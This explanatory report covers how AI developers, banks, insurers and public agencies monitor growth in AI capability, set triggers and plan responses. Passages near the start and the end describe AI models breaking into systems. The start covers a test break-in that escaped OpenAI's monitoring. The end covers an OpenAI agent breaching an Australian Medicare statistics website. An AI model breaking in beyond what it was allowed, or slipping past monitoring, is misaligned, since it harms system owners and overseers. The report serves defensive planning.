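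The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's safeguards that its capability thresholds had not. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High rather than Critical, so a pause triggered only by a Critical rating would have come too late. The test had weaker safeguards than the customer-facing service, and OpenAI believes, based on later testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. It had focused its monitoring on the internal work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. A better estimate of the model's ability would not have closed this gap by itself.

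Pauses after incidents can also cover more work than threshold decisions do. In August OpenAI's threshold decision applied to one model, whereas the response to the break-in covered many kinds of research because they shared the computer systems that had the weakness. But a threshold, unlike an incident pause, can prompt action before any harm, provided that the developer has set it low enough and applies the safeguards wherever the model runs.

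OpenAI has since added checks that don't depend on crossing a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. These reviews would catch a model whose tests had missed a dangerous ability, though OpenAI still decides whether the model passes.

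Anthropic's delay is harder to assess, since neither a threshold nor an incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would postpone training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders cannot judge whether six weeks was enough.

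Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule for itself in February. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic objected to pausing while its competitors continued, since a law would also bind its American rivals.

OpenAI made a related proposal the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on common thresholds, in part because its September pause was costly while rivals carried on. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can still reliably monitor what its model does. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

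Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is available early in training, so it could serve as a first trigger for large developers, much as general tests do for small ones. It doesn't measure a model's skill in hacking or biology, and later training can add such skills without improving the model's predictions of ordinary text. It also depends on the text used and on how the model divides that text into pieces. Developers would have to agree on both before they could set a useful common limit, and an outside party would have to hold the test text to prevent contamination.

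## How organisations that use AI plan and monitor

A deployer can draw on five kinds of evidence about AI models, but it controls only some of them.

| Source | Who controls it | When the deployer usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' system cards and release notes | The supplier | On the day of release or later |
| Outside evaluations | The evaluator, who often depends on the supplier for access | Mostly after release |
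| Its own tests on its own tasks | The deployer | Once it can use the model, usually when the model goes on sale |
| Staff use | The deployer | After staff have started using the model |
| Incidents | The deployer for its own; other organisations decide when to disclose theirs | After something has gone wrong |

A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model's abilities and safety. It covers only what the developer chose to test. Release notes list changes, which deployers need to know about because a supplier can replace the model behind a service they already use. A deployer that records the model's version can check whether a sudden rise in errors coincided with a replacement.

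Some deployers see a model before it goes on sale. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected technology and financial firms use a preview of Claude Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software, according to Linklaters' *What Claude Mythos means for financial services firms' operational resilience*. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that the chief executive of Goldman Sachs told analysts the bank had the model and was using it for defence. The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reports that British authorities planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges about the model. A medium-sized firm is more likely to get a briefing than the model itself. Early access also has to continue because, as Linklaters points out, a newer model may find flaws that the last one missed.

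### Tests on the deployer's own work

Law firms have published some of the clearest examples of a deployer's own tests. Linklaters wrote 50 hard questions on English law, of the kind that would need a specialist lawyer about two years qualified. Senior lawyers mark each answer out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. The best of four models scored 4.4 in October 2023. Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* reports that the best score had risen to 6.4 by February 2025, because the answers were more often right and the citations more accurate.

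Linklaters concluded from its test that nobody should use the models for legal advice without expert supervision, but that a supervised model could be useful for first drafts. To use the test as a trigger, the firm would also need to name the score at which it would change this recommendation. Linklaters publishes its questions and answers, which lets others check the marking but also means that later models could be trained on them.

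Such tests take a lot of work and soon go out of date. In April 2025, 23 legal experts at the Australian firm Allens (2025) marked seven models' answers to 30 questions, at least 210 answers in all. Allens soon had to list several newer models it hadn't tested. A deployer could run a few of its test questions on every new release and ask the full expert panel to mark answers only when a model does noticeably better than the previous one.

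Staff use and incident logs can reveal problems that no test covers, such as employees pasting confidential files into an unapproved tool. They show how today's tools behave in practice, but little about what the next model will be able to do.

### What deployers have published

Few deployers publish plans that connect AI capabilities with triggers and named owners, and examples from hospitals and public bodies seem especially scarce. General guidance doesn't fill this gap. For example, the *AI Maturity Matrix Summary* from Business in the Community, a British charity that promotes responsible business, sets out four levels of maturity. The steps include mapping AI tools, keeping a risk register and assessing critical suppliers, but not tracking how models' abilities change, so an organisation could complete them all and still be unprepared for the next model release.

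Banking is better documented, though mostly through what supervisors ask of banks. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that most finance officials preparing for the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in April 2026 expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. The AI model Mythos changed the agenda in little more than a week. The surprise suggests that few of the officials had a trigger ready for such a model, though a meeting's agenda is only indirect evidence of their contingency plans.

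On 22 April a British industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Just over three weeks later, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank and the Treasury warned that current models could already do more than a skilled cybersecurity practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and told regulated firms to find and repair flaws more quickly. Both statements could be true, but a claim to be prepared is hard to judge without a figure such as the number of days a bank takes to repair a serious flaw. The Bank had also warned the government that voluntary monitoring of AI was not frequent or systematic enough, according to Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting*.

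On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the banks that the ECB supervises directly. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) gives the number of banks as 110.

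Buch also wanted banks to review the metrics and tolerance thresholds in their risk frameworks, which should cover both a bank's own use of advanced models and its indirect exposure to them. A tolerance threshold could serve as a trigger if the bank also specified who is responsible and what action to take. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027. The delay is reasonable, but it means supervisors will receive some of their regular data five months late.

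The banks' plans go to their supervisors, so outsiders can't tell how many contain real triggers. The FCA may provide more evidence. Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) reports that it was collecting examples in June 2026 for a publication on good and poor practice with AI. In December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies.

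### Sorting measures by scenario

An organisation with several scenarios has to decide which preparations to fund now. appliedAI Institute has done this for European public decision-makers. It starts from an expected impact, such as the loss of entry-level jobs, and looks for a measure to address it. It then rates the measure by the size of the impact, how likely Europe is to need the measure, and how soon. The full list of measures, counted below, has one more no-regret measure and one more conditional measure than the institute's summary.

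| When the measure is needed | Number | Probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every projection | 20 | 100% | Faster public procurement, a retraining platform |
| In the two faster projections | 8 | 95% | An early warning system, preparation for cyberattacks by AI agents |
| In the fastest projection only | 5 | 45% | Rapid intervention mechanisms, emergency fiscal measures |

The 95% is the sum of the institute's probabilities for continued and accelerated progress. It is the chance that Europe will need the measure, not the chance that the measure will work.

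The early warning system fits poorly into this scheme, because a government needs it to find out which projection is coming true. Its label does little harm when the system's probability is 95%. But a more sceptical government using the same method might give a plateau a 40% chance. The system's probability would then fall to 60%, and the government might postpone the tool it could use to find out that its forecast was wrong. The appliedAI Institute partly avoids this problem by including mandatory AI monitoring among its no-regret measures.

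Preparation for AI-run cyberattacks also seems to be in the wrong group. The institute's definition of a no-regret measure covers impacts that are already emerging, and the British authorities' warning in May was about existing models, which would remain dangerous even if progress stopped. An organisation should therefore review how it has sorted its measures whenever the evidence changes, even if its probabilities stay the same.

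A measure can also look safe because it's vague. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* offers "no-regret" strategies for four scenarios, such as starting small and planning technology and talent together. Few managers would object to these, but to judge whether they are worthwhile in every scenario, a company would have to turn them into specific actions with a cost, such as training 200 employees by June.

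### Rapid intervention mechanisms

The hardest measure to assign to a projection is "rapid intervention mechanisms", appliedAI Institute's term for arrangements that allow a fast policy response to an unexpected jump in capability. The institute assigns them only to its fastest projection. A government that followed this assignment might wait for signs of acceleration before setting them up, but it would have the least time to do so in that projection. The institute also notes that public procurement is slow.

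Suppose a mechanism costs €10 million, takes 18 months to build and would prevent €100 million of damage if progress accelerated. A government that waits for its trigger gets only six months' warning, so it spends the same €10 million on an improvised version that prevents €20 million of damage.

| | Build now | Wait for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain if progress accelerates | €90 million | €10 million |
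| Net gain if it doesn't | –€10 million | €0 |
| Expected gain at a 45% chance of acceleration | €35 million | €4.5 million |
| Expected gain at a 15% chance | €5 million | €1.5 million |

Building now is better if the chance of acceleration is above about 11%. But waiting is better if the trigger gives 18 months' warning, because the government can then build the full mechanism after the trigger and pay for it only if it's needed. At a 45% chance of acceleration, waiting would be worth €40.5 million, compared with €35 million for building now. The decision therefore depends on whether the warning is longer than the time needed to build, which the 45% label doesn't show.

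The institute does order its list by urgency, and it places these mechanisms 13th of 33, ahead of ten no-regret measures. A government that worked down the list would reach them fairly early, unless it funded all the no-regret measures first.

A government could also misuse emergency powers or invoke them after a false alarm. To reduce this risk, officials could draft the legislation now, agree who may invoke it and rehearse its use, but leave the powers inactive until parliament decides to bring them into force.

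Some of this preparation would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Australia intends to handle AI incidents within its general crisis framework, but Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that it could fall back on cyber arrangements that don't suit them. The proposed plan would bring together AI companies, experts and data-centre operators. Officials would need the same contacts for a serious incident involving today's models, so it makes sense to treat building them as a no-regret measure.

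### An insurer with 2,000 staff

To illustrate, a hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff could use the whole method, from scenarios to actions. In its low-impact scenario, AI drafts letters to customers. In the moderate-impact scenario, AI completes claims tasks that would take a person a day. In the high-impact scenario, widely available models find flaws in the insurer's software faster than the insurer can repair them.

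| | Low: letters | Moderate: day-long claims | High: software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of AI drafts with no factual error | Share of 60 past claims that the best available model handles correctly | Outside reports on models' ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in business software |
| Trigger | 95% of 200 drafts, two months running | 50% | A credible report that any model can do this without expert help, even if few people can use it |
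| Owner | Head of customer service | Chief claims officer | Head of information security |
| Action | Use AI for all routine letters, with spot checks | Start supervised trials and retrain claims staff | Take unneeded systems off the internet, then double repair capacity |
| Lag | 4 months: 2 to measure, 1 to decide, 1 to implement | 12 months: 3 to measure, 1 to decide, 8 to implement | 8 months: 1 to measure, 1 to decide, 6 to implement |

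The insurer controls the evidence for its low scenario, but it still has to choose the right measure. If it counted the drafts that staff sent without correction, the number could rise simply because staff had stopped reading them. A second person should therefore check a sample of the drafts.

For the moderate scenario, the insurer chooses past claims that each took a day and removes personal details. It also needs a contract that stops the supplier from training on the claims. Experienced handlers mark the results without knowing which came from a model. The insurer might require a score of 90% before handing over claims work, but it sets the trigger at 50% because retraining takes so long. With only 60 claims, a score of 50% is consistent with a true rate from about 37% to 63%, so a change of a few points between tests is weak evidence of a real change. The insurer runs the test every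 quarter and after each major release.

The indicator for the high scenario lies outside the insurer. Suppose the insurer learns of 30 serious flaws a month and can repair 40, so it has no backlog. AI then helps its software suppliers find more flaws, and the insurer learns of 60 a month, so a backlog grows by 20 a month. If the insurer immediately starts doubling its repair capacity, which takes six months, the backlog will reach 120 before the new capacity is ready. The insurer can then repair 80 flaws a month, 20 more than it learns of, so clearing the backlog takes another six months.

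That backlog counts only flaws reported to the insurer. If criminals use a model to find flaws and keep them secret, the backlog can stay at zero while the danger grows. The incident log will also be empty until the insurer notices an attack. The insurer therefore has to follow outside evaluations, suppliers' system cards and warnings from supervisors.

The trigger includes models with restricted access because other developers may soon offer similar abilities more widely. Linklaters cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI's cyber capability doubles as often as every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple during the insurer's eight-month lag, and the earlier formula would put the alert level at about 31% of the dangerous level. The insurer has no such score for its own software, so it uses restricted models as a rougher warning. Comparable models may not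 take eight months to become widely available.

An insurer that adopted this table at the end of 2026 should treat the third trigger as already met, without waiting another month for a confirming reading. On 31 July the EU's banking, insurance and securities supervisors warned that AI-enabled tools could rapidly discover and exploit flaws, including in infrastructure that many firms share (EIOPA, *ESA Statement on frontier AI models*, 2026).

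The insurer could follow Buch's advice to banks and start with systems that outsiders can reach through the internet. It may be able to disconnect some of these within days, but doubling repair capacity takes longer. Faster repairs can also disrupt services if firms manage the changes badly, the Bank of England warns, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). If one repair in a hundred causes an outage, 40 repairs a month would cause about five outages a year, and 80 would cause about ten. Some of the money for extra repairs should therefore go to testing them. Attackers don't have this burden, as the European supervisors point out in Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

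### Tabletop exercises

Some entries in the insurer's table are guesses. For example, the table gives the head of information security a month to decide, but she may not have the authority to spend the money or may be on leave when the report arrives. The insurer can test such guesses with little effort by running a tabletop exercise, in which a small group talks through an invented event and decides what it would do.

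*Test your scenario* (2026), a guide from Australia's National AI Centre, describes how to run a one-hour scenario exercise with three to five people, including a facilitator. Participants do not see the scenario until the day of the exercise. They spend ten minutes on the briefing and ten on a first discussion. For the next half hour, the facilitator adds "injects", new pieces of information that raise the pressure. In the last ten minutes, the group agrees on up to three governance problems and one to three actions that it can realistically take in the next few months.

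The facilitator's main job is to press for specifics. If somebody says that the team would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it. Such questions can reveal that two managers each expect the other to act when a reading passes its trigger, which a dashboard can't show. The National AI Centre also advises facilitators to promise that nobody will be blamed, since this makes people more likely to admit such gaps.

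Its three ready-made scenarios involve a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations. All concern tools already in use, so they would help the insurer with its letters but wouldn't test how it would respond to a jump in capability. The insurer could test that by writing its own scenario in the same format.

In one such exercise, a supplier announces on a Friday afternoon that a restricted AI model has found a serious flaw in the insurer's claims software. The first inject is that a repair exists but normally needs five days of testing. The group must choose between installing it untested and closing the customer website for the weekend. The second inject is that the head of information security is away. Her deputy can close the website but can't approve the contract for extra repair staff, and the committee that can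 approve it won't meet for seven weeks. The insurer then knows that "1 month to decide" is too short. It can correct that figure or, better, give the deputy the authority to approve the contract.

Larger exercises can test several organisations together. The American cybersecurity agency CISA ran exercises with companies and foreign partners to see how they would share information during an AI incident and where their response plans fell short (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*). The insurer could start by inviting its main software supplier, because it depends on that supplier to write repairs.

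A discussion can't show whether backups work or whether staff can install 80 repairs a month, so the insurer also needs technical drills. A real attack may also leave too little time for discussion. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warns that response times have shrunk from days to minutes, according to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*. Five managers can't meet that quickly, so the insurer should use the exercise to decide in advance which systems the night shift may disconnect without asking anyone.

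## When capabilities change faster than the review cycle

A night shift with authority to disconnect systems can act within minutes, but the plan that gave it this authority may be a year old. Models may have improved a great deal since then. This worry leads to an argument that scenario-based monitoring can't keep up with AI:

1. Organisations review their plans at intervals, often once a year.
2. Within one interval, AI capabilities can move from one scenario to another.
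3. After planners notice the change, the response takes further months or years.
4. The response therefore comes too late.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that governments take years to put rules into effect, while the technology changes in months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. Sarma and colleagues similarly expect annual assessments to be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

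Few would dispute that organisations review their plans at intervals and take time to respond. Whether capabilities move between scenarios faster than that is an empirical question. Even if they do, an organisation can still respond in time by setting its alert level low enough. The argument holds only if that level would be too low to be useful.

### Public procurement and the 16-hour level

Suppose a public agency faces the same danger as the hospital, a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and has to buy a new system to protect itself. appliedAI Institute puts public procurement at 12 to 24 months, which would make up most of the agency's response lag. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times during a 12-month purchase, so the alert level is 16 hours halved three times, or 2 hours. During a 24-month purchase it doubles six times, so the alert level falls to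 15 minutes.

| Time to buy the system | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.9 hours | 2 hours | 56 minutes |
| 18 months | 2.7 hours | 42 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 24 months | 1.5 hours | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

These levels leave no time for noticing the change or deciding to buy.

The agency would learn very little from a reading of 15 minutes. The horizon would have to double six more times to reach 16 hours, which takes about 18 months at the fastest rate in the table and 42 months at the slowest, so the agency would be committing to a large purchase without knowing which to expect. The three-minute level is even less useful. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so the agency would have started buying when that model came out in March 2023 and finished more than a year before METR reported any model at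 16 hours.

A level of 2 hours is more reasonable. In the January 2026 figures from METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes. METR added o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025, almost 13 months before it added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 16 hours or more. That looks like it would have been just enough time for a purchase that takes 12 months.

But the January figures came from a revised set of tasks. On the older tasks, which METR used in 2025, o3 reached only 94 minutes. GPT-5, which METR added in August, was the first model to exceed 2 hours on those tasks, at 138 minutes. An agency that waited for that result would have had nine months to complete a purchase that takes at least 12 months.

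No agency could have used a 15-minute time horizon as the signal to start a 24-month purchase, because models passed that level before anyone was publishing the measure. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already about an hour.

### Trends and forecasts that events overtook

A planner setting an alert level needs a rough estimate of how fast capabilities are growing, and these estimates have changed quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models complete with 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either trend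 predicted.

The change in doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 would matter even without those two models. In November, a planner would have expected an eightfold increase to take 24 months, but by February the estimate would have fallen to 14. An organisation that reviewed its plans every November would have kept using the longer figure for most of a year.

AISI doesn't know whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend. Its set has only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can't show how far ahead of the trend the model was. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The 4.7-month doubling time is more reliable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tests.

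A harder test did not stay useful any longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model was originally expected to pass until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

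GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed AISI's cyber range test, came out on 9 July. GPT-6 Astra, which always passed it, followed eight weeks later, on 3 September. That is less time than passes between two quarterly reviews. The test probably exaggerates the contrast, because a pass-or-fail result can make a modest gain in skill look like a sudden change. It was also easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

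Forecasts have had a more mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. It included questions about the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year and when that horizon would reach eight hours.

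| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's start, METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', so most of the growth the experts expected by December had occurred with more than seven months of the year left. This didn't prove the experts wrong, and a median forecast should turn out too low about half the time anyway.

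The experts' longer forecast of 2030 looks harder to defend. A horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in about February 2027, so 2030 implies a severe slowdown. The experts may have good reasons to expect one, but an organisation that adopted 2030 as a cautious planning date would have very little protection if the slowdown didn't come.

These cases aren't a fair sample, because forecasts that prove too slow attract more attention than accurate ones. They show that capabilities can change faster than an annual review can track, and sometimes faster than a quarterly one can, but not how often this happens.

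### Steady growth and slow adoption

Broader measurements show much steadier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of growth at that pace. On this measure, quarterly reviewers would rarely see a large, unexpected jump.

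In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the index's growth had sped up earlier, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A planner who extended the older trend for two years from that date would have been about 14 points too low, or almost a year behind. Since the change, the overall score has been fairly predictable.

Steady growth in capabilities makes alert levels more dependable, but if that growth is fast, capabilities can still pass an alert level between two reviews. An overall score can also hide a jump in one skill, which may be the only skill that matters to an organisation with a specific risk scenario.

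Another objection is that the effects of AI may lag well behind its capabilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of a method from its development into products, their adoption and their spread through the economy. Electricity did little for factories until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors, which took decades. If AI follows this pattern, its capabilities may move from one scenario to another in months while the consequences take years, and an annual review will often be frequent enough.

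appliedAI Institute partly agrees. It calls the distance between what AI can do and what organisations achieve with it the "execution gap", and says that this gap mainly determines AI's realised impact. Many small and medium-sized companies lack even basic digital infrastructure. American firms have also taken up AI much more slowly than the models have improved.

Suppose 20% of the firms in an industry use AI for bookkeeping, and the share grows by six percentage points a year. A new model then makes AI bookkeeping far more accurate. If adoption continues at the same pace, the share will be 26% when an agency that plans retraining holds its next annual review. Most of the model's effect will still be to come, so the agency will have time to respond. It should still check how deeply firms use AI, as well as how many use it.

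### Risks that need only one capable user

The diffusion objection works for harms that build up as many organisations adopt AI. It doesn't work for harms that one person can cause.

| Risk | Who must use AI before harm occurs | Evidence that arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Many employers | Adoption and employment figures |
| Loss of customers to a cheaper rival | One or a few competitors | The organisation's own tests of new models |
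| A break-in through a software flaw | One attacker | Capability tests, if the response is short |
| Help with making a pathogen | One person or a small group with a laboratory | Capability tests before release |

A break-in may need very little money, and no industry has to reorganise before it can happen. According to Help Net Security, the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. One criminal could afford ten such runs, which would cost $1,680.

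The attacker would still need a model that cooperates, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that customers face. The attacker could avoid those safeguards by using a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI found that two recent models of this kind matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a shorter gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. If the gap holds for harder attacks, an agency that begins a 12-month purchase on the day a closed model shows a dangerous ability will finish at least five months after criminals can download something similar. Two models are thin evidence for this prediction, but the purchase would arrive in time only if the gap were at least 12 months.

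Real networks may also be harder to attack, since Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

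Slow diffusion makes the problem of speed worse for attacks that use AI. One attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available, while thousands of hospitals and councils each have to approve, buy and install their protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders have AI too, but a defence protects only the organisations that install it, so it depends on the slow adoption their argument describes.

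Biological risks fall somewhere in between. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone. That ratio could describe a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would pose very different levels of danger. Someone with a protocol would also still need equipment, materials and practical skill to make the virus. These requirements limit how many people could cause harm, but harm could still occur before AI is widely adopted.

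An organisation can therefore keep an annual review for jobs, training and most questions of competition, and use a faster process for security. Sarma and colleagues say that security measures should depend on whether a capability meaningfully changes the existing danger, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders. A higher test score alone may not mean that the danger has changed.

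### Whether faster reviews would help

Sarma and colleagues want monitoring to resemble quantitative finance more than traditional technology forecasting. Analysts would follow several indicators in real time and look for sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends. An organisation would notice changes sooner, but would still need as long to decide and act.

The public agency's alert level shows how much difference this makes. The table assumes a four-month doubling time, a dangerous level of 16 hours and one month to make a decision.

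| Arrangement | Time to notice | Time to buy | Total lag | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual review | 12 months | 12 months | 25 months | 13 minutes |
| Quarterly review | 3 months | 12 months | 16 months | 1 hour |
| Continuous monitoring | None | 12 months | 13 months | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Quarterly review, contract agreed in advance | 3 months | 3 months | 7 months | 4 hours 45 minutes |
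| Continuous monitoring, contract agreed in advance | None | 3 months | 4 months | 8 hours |

Replacing an annual review with a quarterly one helps a good deal. Moving from quarterly review to continuous monitoring raises the alert level by only 41 more minutes, unless the agency also buys faster. An agency with money for one improvement should spend it on faster contracting. The appliedAI Institute lists frameworks and templates for rapid AI purchases among its no-regret measures, and the table strongly supports including them.

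A contract signed in advance may commit the agency to the wrong solution. The Centre for Future Generations similarly worries that the AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. To reduce this risk, the agency could agree prices for skilled staff and several kinds of security work, and choose the product only when it places an order.

Continuous monitoring is also limited by how quickly evaluators produce measurements. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every release. When it published the Mythos Preview figure in May, it had none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. An agency that checks METR's page every morning learns nothing new between updates. Frequent readings can also cause more false alarms. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost six points wide, or about five months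 of growth, so a rise of one or two points between models may be noise.

Capabilities arrive in steps, so it makes sense to hold reviews when models are released, but releases are frequent. Epoch AI lists twelve models released in July 2026 alone, none of which beat the existing record on its index. An organisation that held a full review for each would soon stop taking the reviews seriously. The index had only twelve new records between December 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. An organisation could manage a short meeting after each new record on its chosen indicator, and hold a full review only if the result could change a decision.

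Such a rule would miss improvements that arrive without a release. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview that solved a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before, and AISI concluded that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model. An organisation should therefore also hold a review after a major outside evaluation or a warning from a public authority. The NCSC issued such a warning on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing how all organisations should calculate risk, and the agency asked British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

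The remaining fix is to add a safety margin. A planner who distrusts her estimate of the doubling time can add six months to the response lag and lower the alert level to match. With continuous monitoring and a contract agreed in advance, the agency's alert level would fall from 8 hours to 2 hours 50 minutes, which is still informative. With a quarterly review and a 12-month purchase, it would fall from 1 hour to 21 minutes. Organisations that respond slowly therefore most need a margin but are least able to use one.

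Organisations can build the margin into their defences instead. The NCSC's advice includes preparing to isolate compromised systems while critical services continue, keeping tested backups, removing internet access from systems that don't need it, and fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice is new, but a late response is much less harmful if the organisation can contain the first attack and recover from it, which the argument from speed leaves out. Most of these are no-regret measures, so an organisation can start on them without waiting for a trigger.

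Some projects take too long for any trigger to give enough warning. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building a national cyber defence that uses AI, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that it may take five years. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber capability would double almost 13 times in that time, and the formula would put the alert level at about one seven-thousandth of the dangerous level. Nobody should expect the trend to continue that long, and no test could meaningfully measure capability so far below the dangerous level. The government therefore has to use the evidence it already has to decide whether to build such a system. Monitoring can then help it change the design during construction, if the contracts allow it.

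## When a risk does not yet show inside the institution

A hospital board that wants to know whether AI-assisted attacks threaten its patient records will probably look first at the hospital's own incident log, but an empty log doesn't show that there is no present risk. The log could be empty because the hospital is safe, or because a model can do the harm but nobody has used it against the hospital yet. It could also be empty because the hospital hasn't detected harm that has already occurred, or because staff know about the harm and haven't told the board.

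### A capability that nobody has used yet

An empty log is weak evidence even when conditions stay the same. Suppose attacks occur at random at a steady average rate. At one attack a year, the chance of three years without one is about 5%, so a hospital with no attacks in three years can be fairly confident that the true rate was lower. At one attack every two years, the chance is 22%, so the same record doesn't rule out that rate.

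The log also reflects only what attackers could do in the past. Suppose a newly released model raises the rate to two attacks a year. The hospital would still have an 85% chance of getting through the first month without an attack, and its log would then look the same as before even though the danger had at least doubled.

An institution that has not yet seen a risk internally can use evidence from outside. By late May 2026, Australia's Department of Home Affairs had warned government agencies that frontier AI was cutting the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in attacks from days to hours. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department's advisory was mandatory and told agencies to fix long-neglected basic security. About three weeks later, an OpenAI agent broke into a website for statistics on Medicare,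 Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* calls this the first incident of its kind in Australia. The Australian government did not learn of the break-in until September, so an agency that waited for a local example would have waited at least until then.

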